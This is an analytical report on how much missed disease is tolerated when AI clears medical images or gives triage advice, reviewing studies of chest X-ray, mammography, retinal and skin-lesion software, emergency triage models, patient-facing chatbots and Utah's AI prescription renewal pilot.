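In most studies of software that clears medical images, researchers ran the software on images that radiologists had already read, then counted how many it would have cleared and how many of those showed disease. A few clinics and hospitals now release patients based on the software's result, but public accounts of that work contain far fewer figures on missed disease.

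### Chest X-rays that radiologists had already read

Louis Plesner, a radiologist in Copenhagen, led two of these studies. The first, from 2023, tested ChestLink, an Oxipit product that picks out chest X-rays it rates as normal with high confidence. The group ran it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. Two chest radiologists labeled the images, and a third settled disagreements. ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.1%, and it correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the study.

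Coverage, the share of images released without a human reader, should include missed abnormal images. ChestLink caught 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. It would have released the 10 it missed along with 120 normal images, for a total of 130, or 8.5% of all images. The miss rate was 0.9%, but the released-case error rate was 7.7%, or one in 13. The rates differ so much because 72% of these patients had an abnormal X-ray.

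Only one of ChestLink's ten misses was critical. It was a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain, and the radiologist had also missed it. ChestLink caught 99.8% of the 617 critical X-rays, while radiologists caught 93.5% in their original reports.

Plesner's group then asked which threshold such software should use, and whether its mistakes were worse than a radiologist's. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* used X-rays taken at four Danish hospitals in the first 12 days of January 2020. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that 1,231 of the 1,961 patients had an abnormal X-ray. The group tested a commercial product at sensitivities of 99.9%, 99.0% and 98.0%, after its vendor had adapted it to give each image one overall score. It correctly cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays at 99.9% sensitivity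 and 52.7% at 98.0%.

That works out to about 180 releases with one miss at the strictest setting, and about 410 releases with 25 misses at the loosest. Coverage rises from 9% to 21%, and roughly one in ten of the additional releases is a miss. One of the missed findings was a tumor in a 67-year-old woman that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported it and sent her for a CT scan. The software caught it at 99.0% sensitivity but missed it at 98.0%.

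A radiologist graded the severity of each missed finding without knowing whether the software or the original report had missed it. A finding was critical if it would have made the radiologist phone the referring doctor at once, check that someone had already acted on it, or explicitly call for a follow-up scan. The original reports had missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays, or 12.8%. When the researchers loosened the software until it missed just as many, its misses were more severe on average. It matched the radiologists' rate of critical misses, about 1.1%, only at a sensitivity of 95.4% (Health Imaging, *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*). The software therefore had to miss only about a third as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists did to match them on critical findings.

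Plesner's explanation is that radiologists know why the patient came in, information the software doesn't have. He concluded that software issuing normal reports by itself has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. This gives the Copenhagen staff who wanted a stricter limit for AI a better reason than instinct, at least for chest X-rays. It also suggests setting an error budget by capping critical misses at radiologists' current rate.

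### What a conservative threshold costs

In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024), Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues compared a vendor's threshold with one of their own, using 1,670 X-rays taken over two weeks in 2016 at two Dutch hospitals. The software, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, scores ten kinds of abnormality from 0 to 100. It has no score for "normal", so the researchers subtracted the highest of the ten scores from 100 to get one. Their conservative threshold kept 95% of the X-rays with any finding for a human reader.

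| X-rays released | Vendor's default | Conservative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (479 in total) | 442 | 254 |
| Clinically irrelevant findings (332) | 202 | 45 |
| Clinically relevant findings (339) | 81 | 11 |
| Urgent findings (501) | 28 | 4 |
| Critical findings (19) | 0 | 0 |
| All (1,670) | 753 | 314 |

The conservative threshold identified 53% of the normal X-rays, compared with 92% at the default threshold. It would have cut the radiologists' workload by 15% instead of 36%. Both workload figures count children's, bedside and incomplete X-rays, which the study left out of the software's analysis. Urgent misses fell from 28 at the default threshold to four at the conservative one. The default would clear 439 more X-rays without a radiologist reading them and add 24 urgent misses, or about one for every 18 additional X-rays cleared.

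Schalekamp and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 98% for urgent and critical findings at the conservative threshold. They calculated it as 254 out of 258, which leaves out the 56 released X-rays with less serious findings. With all 314 releases included, it is 98.7%. But if clinically relevant findings such as an enlarged heart also count as misses, 15 of the 314 releases (4.8%) were wrong.

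The four urgent misses varied in seriousness. A CT scan confirmed one, a mass at the root of the left lung. Another turned out to be a lymph node that earlier scans had shown to be stable. The other two were a small patch of possible infection and suspected scarring from tuberculosis. The researchers suspect that the software missed the mass because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. A stricter threshold would not reliably prevent that kind of miss, because the software may give a very low score to something it was not built to find.

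They call the conservative threshold "clinically acceptable" but don't say what miss rate would have been unacceptable. They suggest that radiologists would probably miss about as much, and that a hospital could choose an even stricter threshold.

### Pooling the chest X-ray studies

In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, including Plesner's from 2023 and the Dutch study. They found an average sensitivity of 97.8% and an average coverage of 42.3%, and concluded that the software is ready for clinical practice. However, they graded the certainty of the evidence as low. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and five had a high risk of bias.

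The coverage figure is also less reliable than it looks. The review calls 42.3% a weighted average, but it is the simple average of the 12 percentages in the review's table, so a dataset of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Two of those percentages are also wrong, because the 28% for Plesner's study and the 53% for Schalekamp's are shares of the normal X-rays. The shares of all X-rays were 8.5% and 18.8%. Correcting these two lowers the average to about 38%.

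Two of the review's largest datasets show how differently software can perform within the same released-case limit. AlJasmi and colleagues studied 1.3 million X-rays of visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, and Subramanian and colleagues studied a million X-rays in India.

| Dataset | Coverage | Misses | Released-case error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 749 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
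| India | 99.8% | 1,011 | 0.10% | 33% |

Both would meet an error budget of 0.2% of released patients. The software in India would do so despite missing a third of the people with an abnormality, because only 0.3% of the group there had one.

The only large study in working conditions came from Moscow's preventive check-ups, and staff at the city health department's center that helped run it wrote the review. The software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays as normal, including 290 that were abnormal, or 0.09% of those cleared. The review gives the software's sensitivity as 99.9%, which is hard to believe. It was calculated as if all 260,058 X-rays the software held back were abnormal, which would mean that 45% of people at a routine check-up had something wrong. Elsewhere the review puts the usual share at 1% to 20%. If the true share was 5%, the software missed about 1% of abnormal X-rays.

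Costs in the Moscow study fell by 43.7% over five months. Vasilev and colleagues propose having two independent products analyze each X-ray and resolving any disagreement in the patient's favor, which they estimate would still save 40.4%. They expect the second product to eliminate clinically significant errors, but it would do so only if the two products never missed the same abnormality, which is unlikely when the abnormality is faint.

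### Silent trials and routine use

In a *silent trial*, software analyzes new images as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial at five hospital sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The software, Annalise CXR Enterprise, labeled 12,422 of 63,083 adult chest X-rays as normal, a coverage of 20%. Experts reviewed cases in which the software and the radiologist's report seemed to disagree. After discarding 412 errors by the program that classified the written reports, they found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly of subtle or overlapping lesions.

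Storey and colleagues put the rate of such misses at 0.05%, dividing 31 misses by all 63,083 X-rays. But the software would have released only 12,422 of them, so the error rate among released cases is 0.25%, or one in 400. The true rate could be higher, because a tumor that both the radiologist and the software overlooked would not have shown up as a disagreement. The study is still stronger evidence than the retrospective studies because it covers a full year of ordinary patients at several hospitals.

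British hospitals can't yet let software clear X-rays on its own, because a human has to sign off every report. At Kettering General Hospital, for example, software helps staff decide which scans to look at first, but the radiology team still assesses them, according to NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early*.

Routine release of AI reports without human review has begun with people who are mostly healthy. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania uses ChestLink in check-ups for employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. Oxipit describes a clinic where ChestLink reports about 80% of occupational-health X-rays by itself, so the examining doctor can proceed without waiting for a radiologist. That is more than nine times the coverage in Plesner's study. Healthier patients probably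 explain much of the difference, but the threshold may differ too. Coverage alone doesn't show whether releasing those reports without review is safe.

To set up a new site, Oxipit runs ChestLink on the customer's old X-rays and reports, sometimes going back a couple of years, to estimate how many normal X-rays the software can identify "with high certainty". The company expects to automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. The same test could also estimate how many abnormal X-rays the software would miss at that site, which the hospital would need to know before agreeing to an error budget.

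Vestre Viken, a hospital trust in Norway, is moving more slowly. ChestLink drafts reports for normal X-rays there and radiologists check them, although the project's leader told Oxipit that the eventual goal is to drop the check. Starting this way lets the trust count misses on its own patients while a radiologist is still there to catch them. More hospitals may soon face the same choice, because Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026 and plans to develop ChestLink further (Sectra, 2026).

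### The radiologists' debate

Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* describes a debate at RSNA's 2025 meeting between two chest radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania. One of them, Saurabh Jha, argued for autonomous reading and compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, a data point that no pathologist checks by hand. For X-rays taken with portable machines, he would have the software report only the position of any tubes and lines, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated than before, and whether there is air around a lung.

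Laboratories release blood counts without human review under the autoverification rules described earlier. The comparison with X-rays works best for hospital patients, whose doctors see them every day and would notice if a reassuring X-ray didn't fit their condition. It is weaker for check-ups, where a shadow on the X-ray may be the only sign of disease.

Warren Gefter argued that current AI isn't accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough for autonomous use. He described software that reported a hip replacement on a chest X-ray, and software that referred to earlier scans when there weren't any. Autonomous use would also require constant monitoring for declining performance, with real-time alerts, and he said no adequate method exists. Amy Hong of Stanford, who had been asked to pick a winner, sided with neither. She cited her own study, in which up to 20% of AI-written reports contained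 unsupported statements.

AI that writes reports can invent findings, such as a hip replacement the patient never had. A product that only scores an X-ray can't do this, though it can miss a tumor. Gefter accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks, including identifying normal chest X-rays, so the two men disagree less about rule-out triage than about replacing the radiologist's whole report. Gefter's point about monitoring applies to both uses.

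In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) object that radiologists have no agreed definition of "normal". In the Dutch study, 60 of the 314 X-rays released at the conservative threshold had some kind of finding, an error rate of 19%. If only urgent findings count, the rate is 1.3%. A hospital can't set an error budget until it decides whether to count all findings or only urgent ones.

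The second objection is that a correct "normal" result can still mislead. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. Unlike software that sees only the image, a radiologist who reads the referral can recommend the scan.

Nash and colleagues favor cautious adoption. They propose that autonomous software should meet at least the standard the Royal College of Radiologists expects of people who report chest X-rays, which would base the error budget on human practice. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

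Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI is better than people at spotting breast cancer. Under his proposal, radiologists would see only the mammograms that AI had flagged as abnormal. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* reports a reply from Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, who said that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. The largest mammography studies can't show which of them is right, because radiologists in those studies kept reading the images.

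### Mammograms

Screening programs in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Software can replace one of them, which saves work but still leaves a person looking at each image, or it can replace both and clear images without human review.

Sweden's MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, tested the use of AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Software scored the mammograms, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. This reduced the number of readings by 44%. To measure misses, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. In results published in early 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with ordinary double reading.

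MASAI also had an explicit limit, which was that the interval cancer rate with AI could be no more than 20% higher than with double reading. The confidence interval extended to 18% higher, so the trial passed narrowly. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the result doesn't show how many cancers would be missed if no radiologist read the images.

Germany's PRAIM study also doesn't show whether mammograms that AI classes as normal can safely go unread. It followed about 460,000 women screened between 2021 and 2023, roughly half of them with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, according to Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen?*, and the software classed 59.4% of mammograms as normal. The higher detection rate doesn't settle the question because radiologists could see that label but still read the images.

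In a retrospective simulation from Stockholm, *Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms*, Dembrower and colleagues (2020) calculated how many of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening would have been missed if software alone had cleared the lowest-scoring mammograms. Clearing 60% of mammograms this way would have missed none of these cancers, clearing 70% would have missed 0.3%, and clearing 80% would have missed 2.6%. Most of the misses therefore came from the last increase in the share cleared, as with the chest X-rays.

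In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, which it calls a world first for breast screening. Programs in Europe can now try this on real patients, with at least one radiologist still reading the remaining mammograms. Vara's monitoring system sets the operating point for each site, watches for changes in equipment and daily performance, and returns the site to full human reading if any signal leaves its permitted range. The company cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for the certification. The announcement does not give the software's coverage, its miss rate or the permitted range for any signal.

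A program should set its limit on missed cancers as a share of the women who have cancer rather than of all the women whose mammograms are cleared, because so few of the women screened have cancer. The program also has to wait until the next screening round, usually about two years, for interval cancers to appear. By then the software may have cleared hundreds of thousands more mammograms.

### Retinal photographs

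Doctors have used autonomous release longest for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Vara calls IDx-DR, a device that reads photographs of the retina, the first autonomous AI in diagnostic imaging. The FDA authorized it in 2018 for primary care, where it recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months.

To succeed in its trial, this device had to exceed thresholds set in advance of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for more-than-mild retinopathy. Among 819 patients at ten primary care sites, it detected 173 of the 198 who had the condition (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). It therefore released 581 patients, a coverage of 71%. The 25 cases it missed made up 4.3% of the patients released and 12.6% of those with the condition.

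A sensitivity floor of 85% would allow the device to miss nearly 15% of ill patients, compared with the 1% that developers aim for with heart attacks. The higher miss rate can be defended because retinopathy usually worsens over years, so next year's test may catch a miss in time, and because many people with diabetes would otherwise not have their eyes examined at all. This argument fails for anyone who would otherwise have seen a specialist, or who skips the next test because of a normal result.

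Later results on ordinary patients' images were uneven. Lee and colleagues tested seven algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (2021). Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of the algorithms would have fallen below a floor of 85%. The study did not disclose which company's algorithm produced which result. A clinic can't assume that a retinal product meets the floor just because IDx-DR once did.

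### Skin lesions

The largest of these accounts with reported outcomes for patients discharged by software comes from dermatology. Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and her colleagues presented the study at a conference in Vienna (HealthDay, 2026). Two hospital sites used AI in their urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer. The system first checked that each picture was a dermoscopic image, taken with a magnifying skin scope, and of good enough quality. It then classified the lesion, giving priority to the more dangerous diagnoses. Patients with benign results were discharged without a clinician looking at the case. For high-risk cases, a dermatologist reviewed the images remotely.

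Of the 8,391 patients in the pathway, 86% consented to an autonomous decision. The AI classed 37% of patients at one site and 32% at the other as suitable for discharge, but after exclusions the sites discharged 31% and 25%. If patients who refused were as likely as the others to have a benign result, refusals alone would lower the shares to about 32% and 28%, which could explain nearly the whole gap at the first site.

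HealthDay reports that "false negatives were rare" and that the researchers identified no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up. It doesn't give the number of false negatives or the length of follow-up, both of which matter here. The discharge rates imply that between about 2,100 and 2,600 patients went home without a clinician's review. Even if the researchers had traced all of them and found no cancers, the 3/*n* rule would only show that the error rate among released cases was below about 0.14%. They did find some false negatives, so the upper bound must be higher.

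HealthDay also gives no denominator for "rare". Ten missed cancers, for example, would be 0.1% of all 8,391 patients, 0.4% of 2,300 discharged patients and, if 500 patients had skin cancer, 2% of those.

A missed melanoma may take months to change enough for the patient to return, and some patients will go to a different hospital. Researchers could look for such cases by searching cancer registries for the discharged patients after a year or more, or by having dermatologists examine a random sample of those patients. "No adverse outcomes" is a weaker finding than "no missed cancers" because an undiagnosed melanoma has no recorded outcome.

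The benefits are better documented, though the comparison overstates the AI's contribution. The researchers estimate a saving of 2,851 clinician hours compared with seeing patients face to face, a 62% gain in capacity. That is about 20 minutes for each of the 8,391 patients. If the autonomous discharges had produced all of the saving, each would have saved more than an hour, which is implausibly long for a skin appointment. Much of the saving must come from dermatologists working remotely, who discharged another 24% and 25% of patients. A hospital could get that part of the saving without discharging any patient unreviewed.

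Biopsy rates were 26% to 29%, compared with 43% in face-to-face care. The lower rate is an improvement if the avoided biopsies were unnecessary, but missed cancers would also lower it. The number of cancers found per 1,000 patients in each pathway would help distinguish these explanations. A grant from La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, partly funded the study.

### Who set the limits

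Only two of the programs below have a published numerical limit on misses, and in one of them, MASAI, radiologists still read every image. "None stated" means that the accounts described above include no explicit error budget.

| Program | Who chose the operating point | Limit on misses | Coverage | Misses | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink, Denmark, 2023 | Vendor | None stated | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 abnormal; 10 of 130 released | None; experts reread the X-rays |
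| Plesner's second study, 2024 | Researchers | None stated; tested 98% to 99.9% sensitivity | about 9% to 21% | about 1 to 25 of 1,231 abnormal | None; experts reread the X-rays |
| Schalekamp and colleagues | Researchers | None stated | 18.8% | 4 of 520 urgent or critical; 4 of 314 released | CT scans for some misses |
| Moscow check-ups | Not stated | None stated | 54.8% | 290 of about 315,500 released | Not stated |
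| Storey and colleagues (silent trial) | Not stated | None stated | 20% | 31 of 12,422 labeled normal | None stated; compared with radiologists' reports |
| ChestLink, occupational health | Vendor, after analyzing local X-rays | None stated | about 80% | Not stated | Not stated |
| MASAI, mammograms | Researchers | Interval cancers at most 20% above double reading | 0% | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women | About two years |
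| Vara, mammograms | Vendor's monitoring system, for each site | Permitted range, no figure given | Not stated | Not stated | Continuous monitoring; no results given |
| IDx-DR trial, retinas | Developer | Sensitivity above 85% | 71% | 25 of 198 ill; 25 of 581 released | None; experts graded separate images |
| Skin cancer pathway, two sites | Not stated | None stated | 31% and 25% | "Rare", no count given | Length not stated |

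## Automated triage advice, medical answers and prescription renewals

An error budget is harder to set for a chatbot's medical answers than for X-ray screening, because somebody first has to decide what counts as one error. Screening software makes one decision about an X-ray, which doctors can later mark right or wrong. A chatbot writes several paragraphs, and doctors may find parts of the answer right, other parts wrong and something important missing.

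### Counting the errors in an answer

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his chest has hurt since this morning. The chatbot replies with 20 statements about possible causes, antacids and exercise. Nineteen are correct, but the other says he should see a doctor within a week. If he is having a heart attack, following that advice could kill him, yet the answer would score 95% if graded by its share of correct statements.

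The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per statement or per answer. If each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, about 18% of 20-statement answers will contain at least one error. A company could truthfully report either figure. Neither would include omissions, such as a failure to mention that chest pain can be an emergency, because there is no statement to mark wrong.

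A practical solution is to set a separate limit for each type of harmful event. For advice about urgency, the natural measure is the share of patients needing emergency care whom the chatbot tells to wait, a miss rate like the one in rule-out triage. Recommending a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes needs its own limit. Testing each limit also requires its own confirmed cases. By the zero-miss rule, showing that the chatbot misses no more than 1% of emergencies takes 299 confirmed emergencies without a miss, and correct answers to harmless questions don't count toward that total.

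### Signs that a language model may be wrong

Developers can get a confidence score from a language model in several ways, but none directly gives the probability that the medical advice is correct.

One signal is *token probability*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. For an answer of *T* tokens, a common score is the average:

Confidence = (1/T) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

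The probability a model assigns to its answer measures how predictable the wording was. "Call an ambulance" and "go to the emergency room now" give much the same advice but split the probability between them, so a model can look unsure when only its phrasing varies. A popular medical myth may score well because the same wording appeared many times in the model's training data.

Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Software groups the answers by meaning and calculates their *semantic entropy*, where *q* is the share of answers in each group:

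Semantic entropy = −Σ q log q

If all ten answers send the patient to the emergency department, the entropy is 0. If eight do and two tell him to wait, it is about 0.5. This deals with the wording problem, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. A model that makes the same mistake every time also has an entropy of 0, so it appears certain.

Developers can also ask the model how confident it is. The clinical audit by Chatrath and colleagues showed that stated confidence is more useful for some models than for others.

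The remaining approach is a *verifier*, a separate model trained to predict whether an answer is right. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* compares a verifier with entropy on four medical models that process both images and text. The researchers corrupted chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs, corrupted the accompanying text, or paired images with mismatched text. Performance fell sharply, and entropy was only weakly related to whether the answers were correct. Their verifier, a small network that uses the main model's internal activity, improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones by up to 6 to 8 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and it needed fewer than 500 labeled examples to adapt.

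The results on corrupted images suggest that a hospital should include some poor-quality images and confusing messages in the data it uses to calibrate a verifier, since patients will send many of both.

### Answer, ask or abstain

*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* also distinguishes two reasons for low confidence. If a photograph is too blurred to read, the model can request another. If the photograph is clear but the diagnosis is uncertain, a second photograph won't help, and the model should abstain and pass the case to a clinician. Software with a single "reject" option would send both cases to the clinician.

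The calculation that decides whether to release a patient can also decide whether to ask another question. Suppose missing a serious condition is as bad as 100 clinician reviews, so the software should release only patients whose risk is below 1%. A patient with a 3% risk should then go to a clinician, which counts as a loss of one review. But suppose one more question would divide such patients into 80% with a risk of 0.5% and 20% with a risk of 13%. The software could release the first group, with an expected loss of half a review each, and send the second to a clinician. The average loss would fall from 1 review to 0.6, so the question is worth asking if its burden on the patient and the hospital is less than 0.4 of a review.

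The calculation assumes that patients understand the question and answer it accurately. It also shows why coverage should be measured at the end of the conversation, since a case isn't settled yet when the software asks a question.

### Emergency department triage

Emergency departments usually sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts the level and defers when its confidence is low. It makes one prediction from structured data, such as age and vital signs, and another from the short text describing the patient's complaint. The model gives a prediction less weight if the data behind it are incomplete or uncertain, and lowers its confidence if the two predictions disagree.

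All patients still see a clinician before release, whatever triage level they are assigned. The danger is under-triage, which here means assigning too low a priority, because it delays treatment. In training, Qiang and colleagues penalized under-triage three times as heavily as over-triage by the same number of levels.

They tested the model on a held-out fifth of MIMIC-IV-ED, a public dataset of 418,100 emergency visits. Its under-triage rate was 9.6% when it settled every case and 4.7% when it settled only the 80% of cases in which it was most confident. Out of 1,000 patients, the number under-triaged by the model would fall from 96 to about 38. The model would therefore have under-triaged about 58 of the 200 deferred patients, or 29%, so many of its mistakes were in the cases where it was least confident.

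The results are closer when compared with other ways of choosing which cases to defer. *Cost-aware selection*, which uses the same predictions but defers the cases with the highest expected penalty, gave an under-triage rate of 5.1% at 80% coverage. The difference is about three patients in every 1,000. The average penalty, which also counts over-triage and how many levels the model was off by, fell by more, from 0.239 to 0.208.

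Qiang and colleagues also varied the penalty for under-triage, with the model settling every case:

| Penalty for under-triage relative to over-triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 2 prevents 22 under-triages per 1,000 patients and adds 15 over-triages. Raising it from 3 to 5 prevents 16 under-triages but adds 34 over-triages. The paper calls 3 a practical tradeoff but sets no limit on under-triage, so the 4.7% is a measurement and not the result of meeting an error budget.

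It is also hard to judge how dangerous an under-triage rate of 4.7% would be. The paper's formula counts any patient placed in a less urgent level than the label, so moving someone from level 4 to level 5 adds as much to the rate as moving someone from level 1 to level 2. Trauma surgeons' limit of about 5% applies only to severely injured people, so the two figures are not comparable.

The labels are the levels that triage nurses recorded when the patients arrived, so a model is scored on whether it agrees with the nurse, even when the nurse was wrong. In a 2023 study of 5.3 million emergency visits in Northern California, Sax and colleagues compared nurses' levels with the care patients went on to need and judged about a third of the levels wrong. Most of the wrong levels were too urgent, but 3.3% of patients had been under-triaged.

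The study measures agreement with nurses, so it doesn't show whether patients would have fared better or worse. To find out, researchers could count the patients who died or needed intensive care after the model gave them a low priority, and compare that total with the same count for nurses. A trial would also have to measure how long patients waited.

Results on a second dataset, MC-MED, were slightly worse. At 80% coverage, the under-triage rate was 5.3%, and 17.1% of the settled cases had the wrong triage level. Qiang and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, so the results don't show how well a model would work at a new hospital.

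They also tested whether the model can detect bad data. When they replaced patients' complaints with those of patients at other urgency levels, the model's disagreement score ranked an altered record above an intact one 82% of the time. Removing half of the data lowered its reliability scores, as it should. But these tests measure only the warning signals, not the under-triage rate among damaged records that the model would still have settled.

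### Chatbots that advise patients

A patient at home has no triage nurse to check a chatbot's advice, so being told to wait can delay care by days. Researchers at the University of California San Diego tried to reduce that risk by making a chatbot follow 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. Becker's Hospital Review reports that in more than 30,000 simulated conversations, the chatbot picked the right flowchart about 84% of the time and then followed the steps with more than 99% accuracy.

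The 84% figure matters more, because following the wrong flowchart perfectly doesn't help. But an error budget would need the under-triage rate, which here is the share of simulated emergencies that ended in advice to stay at home. The 84% doesn't measure that, since two flowcharts may lead to the same advice.

An independent test published in *Nature Medicine* in early 2026 did measure this for ChatGPT Health, the consumer service OpenAI launched in January. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. They compared the 960 answers with doctors' judgments of how soon each patient needed care.

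The chatbot under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. It also over-triaged about two-thirds of the cases that needed no urgent care, so making it more cautious in every case would have been a poor fix. When a relative played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases often became less urgent.

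That miss rate would exceed any limit discussed so far, but the cases were deliberately difficult. The 16 versions of each case are also not independent patients, so the emergency figure depends on far fewer than 960 independent cases. In a real conversation, the chatbot could ask questions or the patient could add details. OpenAI has since updated its models.

Real conversations can also make the advice worse. A randomized study from Oxford, published in the same journal in February 2026, gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek care. Some used a language model, while a control group used any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the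 right level of care in under 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details. But participants left out symptoms and misread good advice, and a test without patients can't detect either problem. For this kind of software, an error budget should limit how often patients end up doing the wrong thing, which is much harder to measure than errors in what the chatbot writes.

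### Advice that a physician approves

Some systems let AI take the history and leave the decision to a physician. Google's g-AMIE, described in 2025, interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. It drafts a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient, which a primary care physician edits and approves. In a blinded comparison on 60 scenarios with actors playing patients, its interviews and drafts scored higher than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians working under the same restrictions. The clinicians were not used to these restrictions, which may have lowered their scores.

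Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) studied an AI already in use at Cedars-Sinai's virtual urgent care service in Los Angeles. The AI, made by K Health, questions the patient, then suggests a diagnosis and treatment to the physician if its confidence is high enough. Experts reviewed 461 visits and rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians' final decisions. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful.

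These percentages cover only visits for a few common complaints, such as respiratory and urinary symptoms, in which the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation. K Health also funded the work. Even so, experts rated the physicians' decisions as harmful slightly more often than the AI's, so a physician's approval doesn't guarantee fewer errors. How often physicians catch mistakes in AI drafts is a separate question from how good the drafts are.

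A physician approves every case in both systems, so neither settles any without review and their coverage is zero. The AI's rate of harmful recommendations would become an error rate for released cases only if the hospital let it act on its high-confidence recommendations without review.

### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce announced that the startup Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state calls the program the first of its kind in the country. A 2024 law lets Utah's AI policy office suspend particular state rules for companies testing new products, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox.

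The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has made the contract public as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. Patients prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, changes in health and lab tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change a dose. If the answers conflict or fall outside its guidelines, it has to defer to a physician.

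The contract lists 192 drugs, ranging from vitamin E and melatonin to flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and apixaban (a blood thinner). The list includes ibuprofen and naproxen but no opioids, although news reports say it excludes drugs for pain management. An overall error rate would give an unnecessary month of vitamin E, which does little harm, the same weight as a potentially fatal renewal of apixaban for someone who has begun to bleed internally.

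### What 250 reviews can show

The pilot has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews it afterward. From then on, physicians check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says instead that the company would sample only 10% of cases in the second phase.

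Accounts of the first phase differ too. Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* report that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The contract sets the total at 250 patients, and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figure. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, so a per-class count would require about 2,250 reviews.

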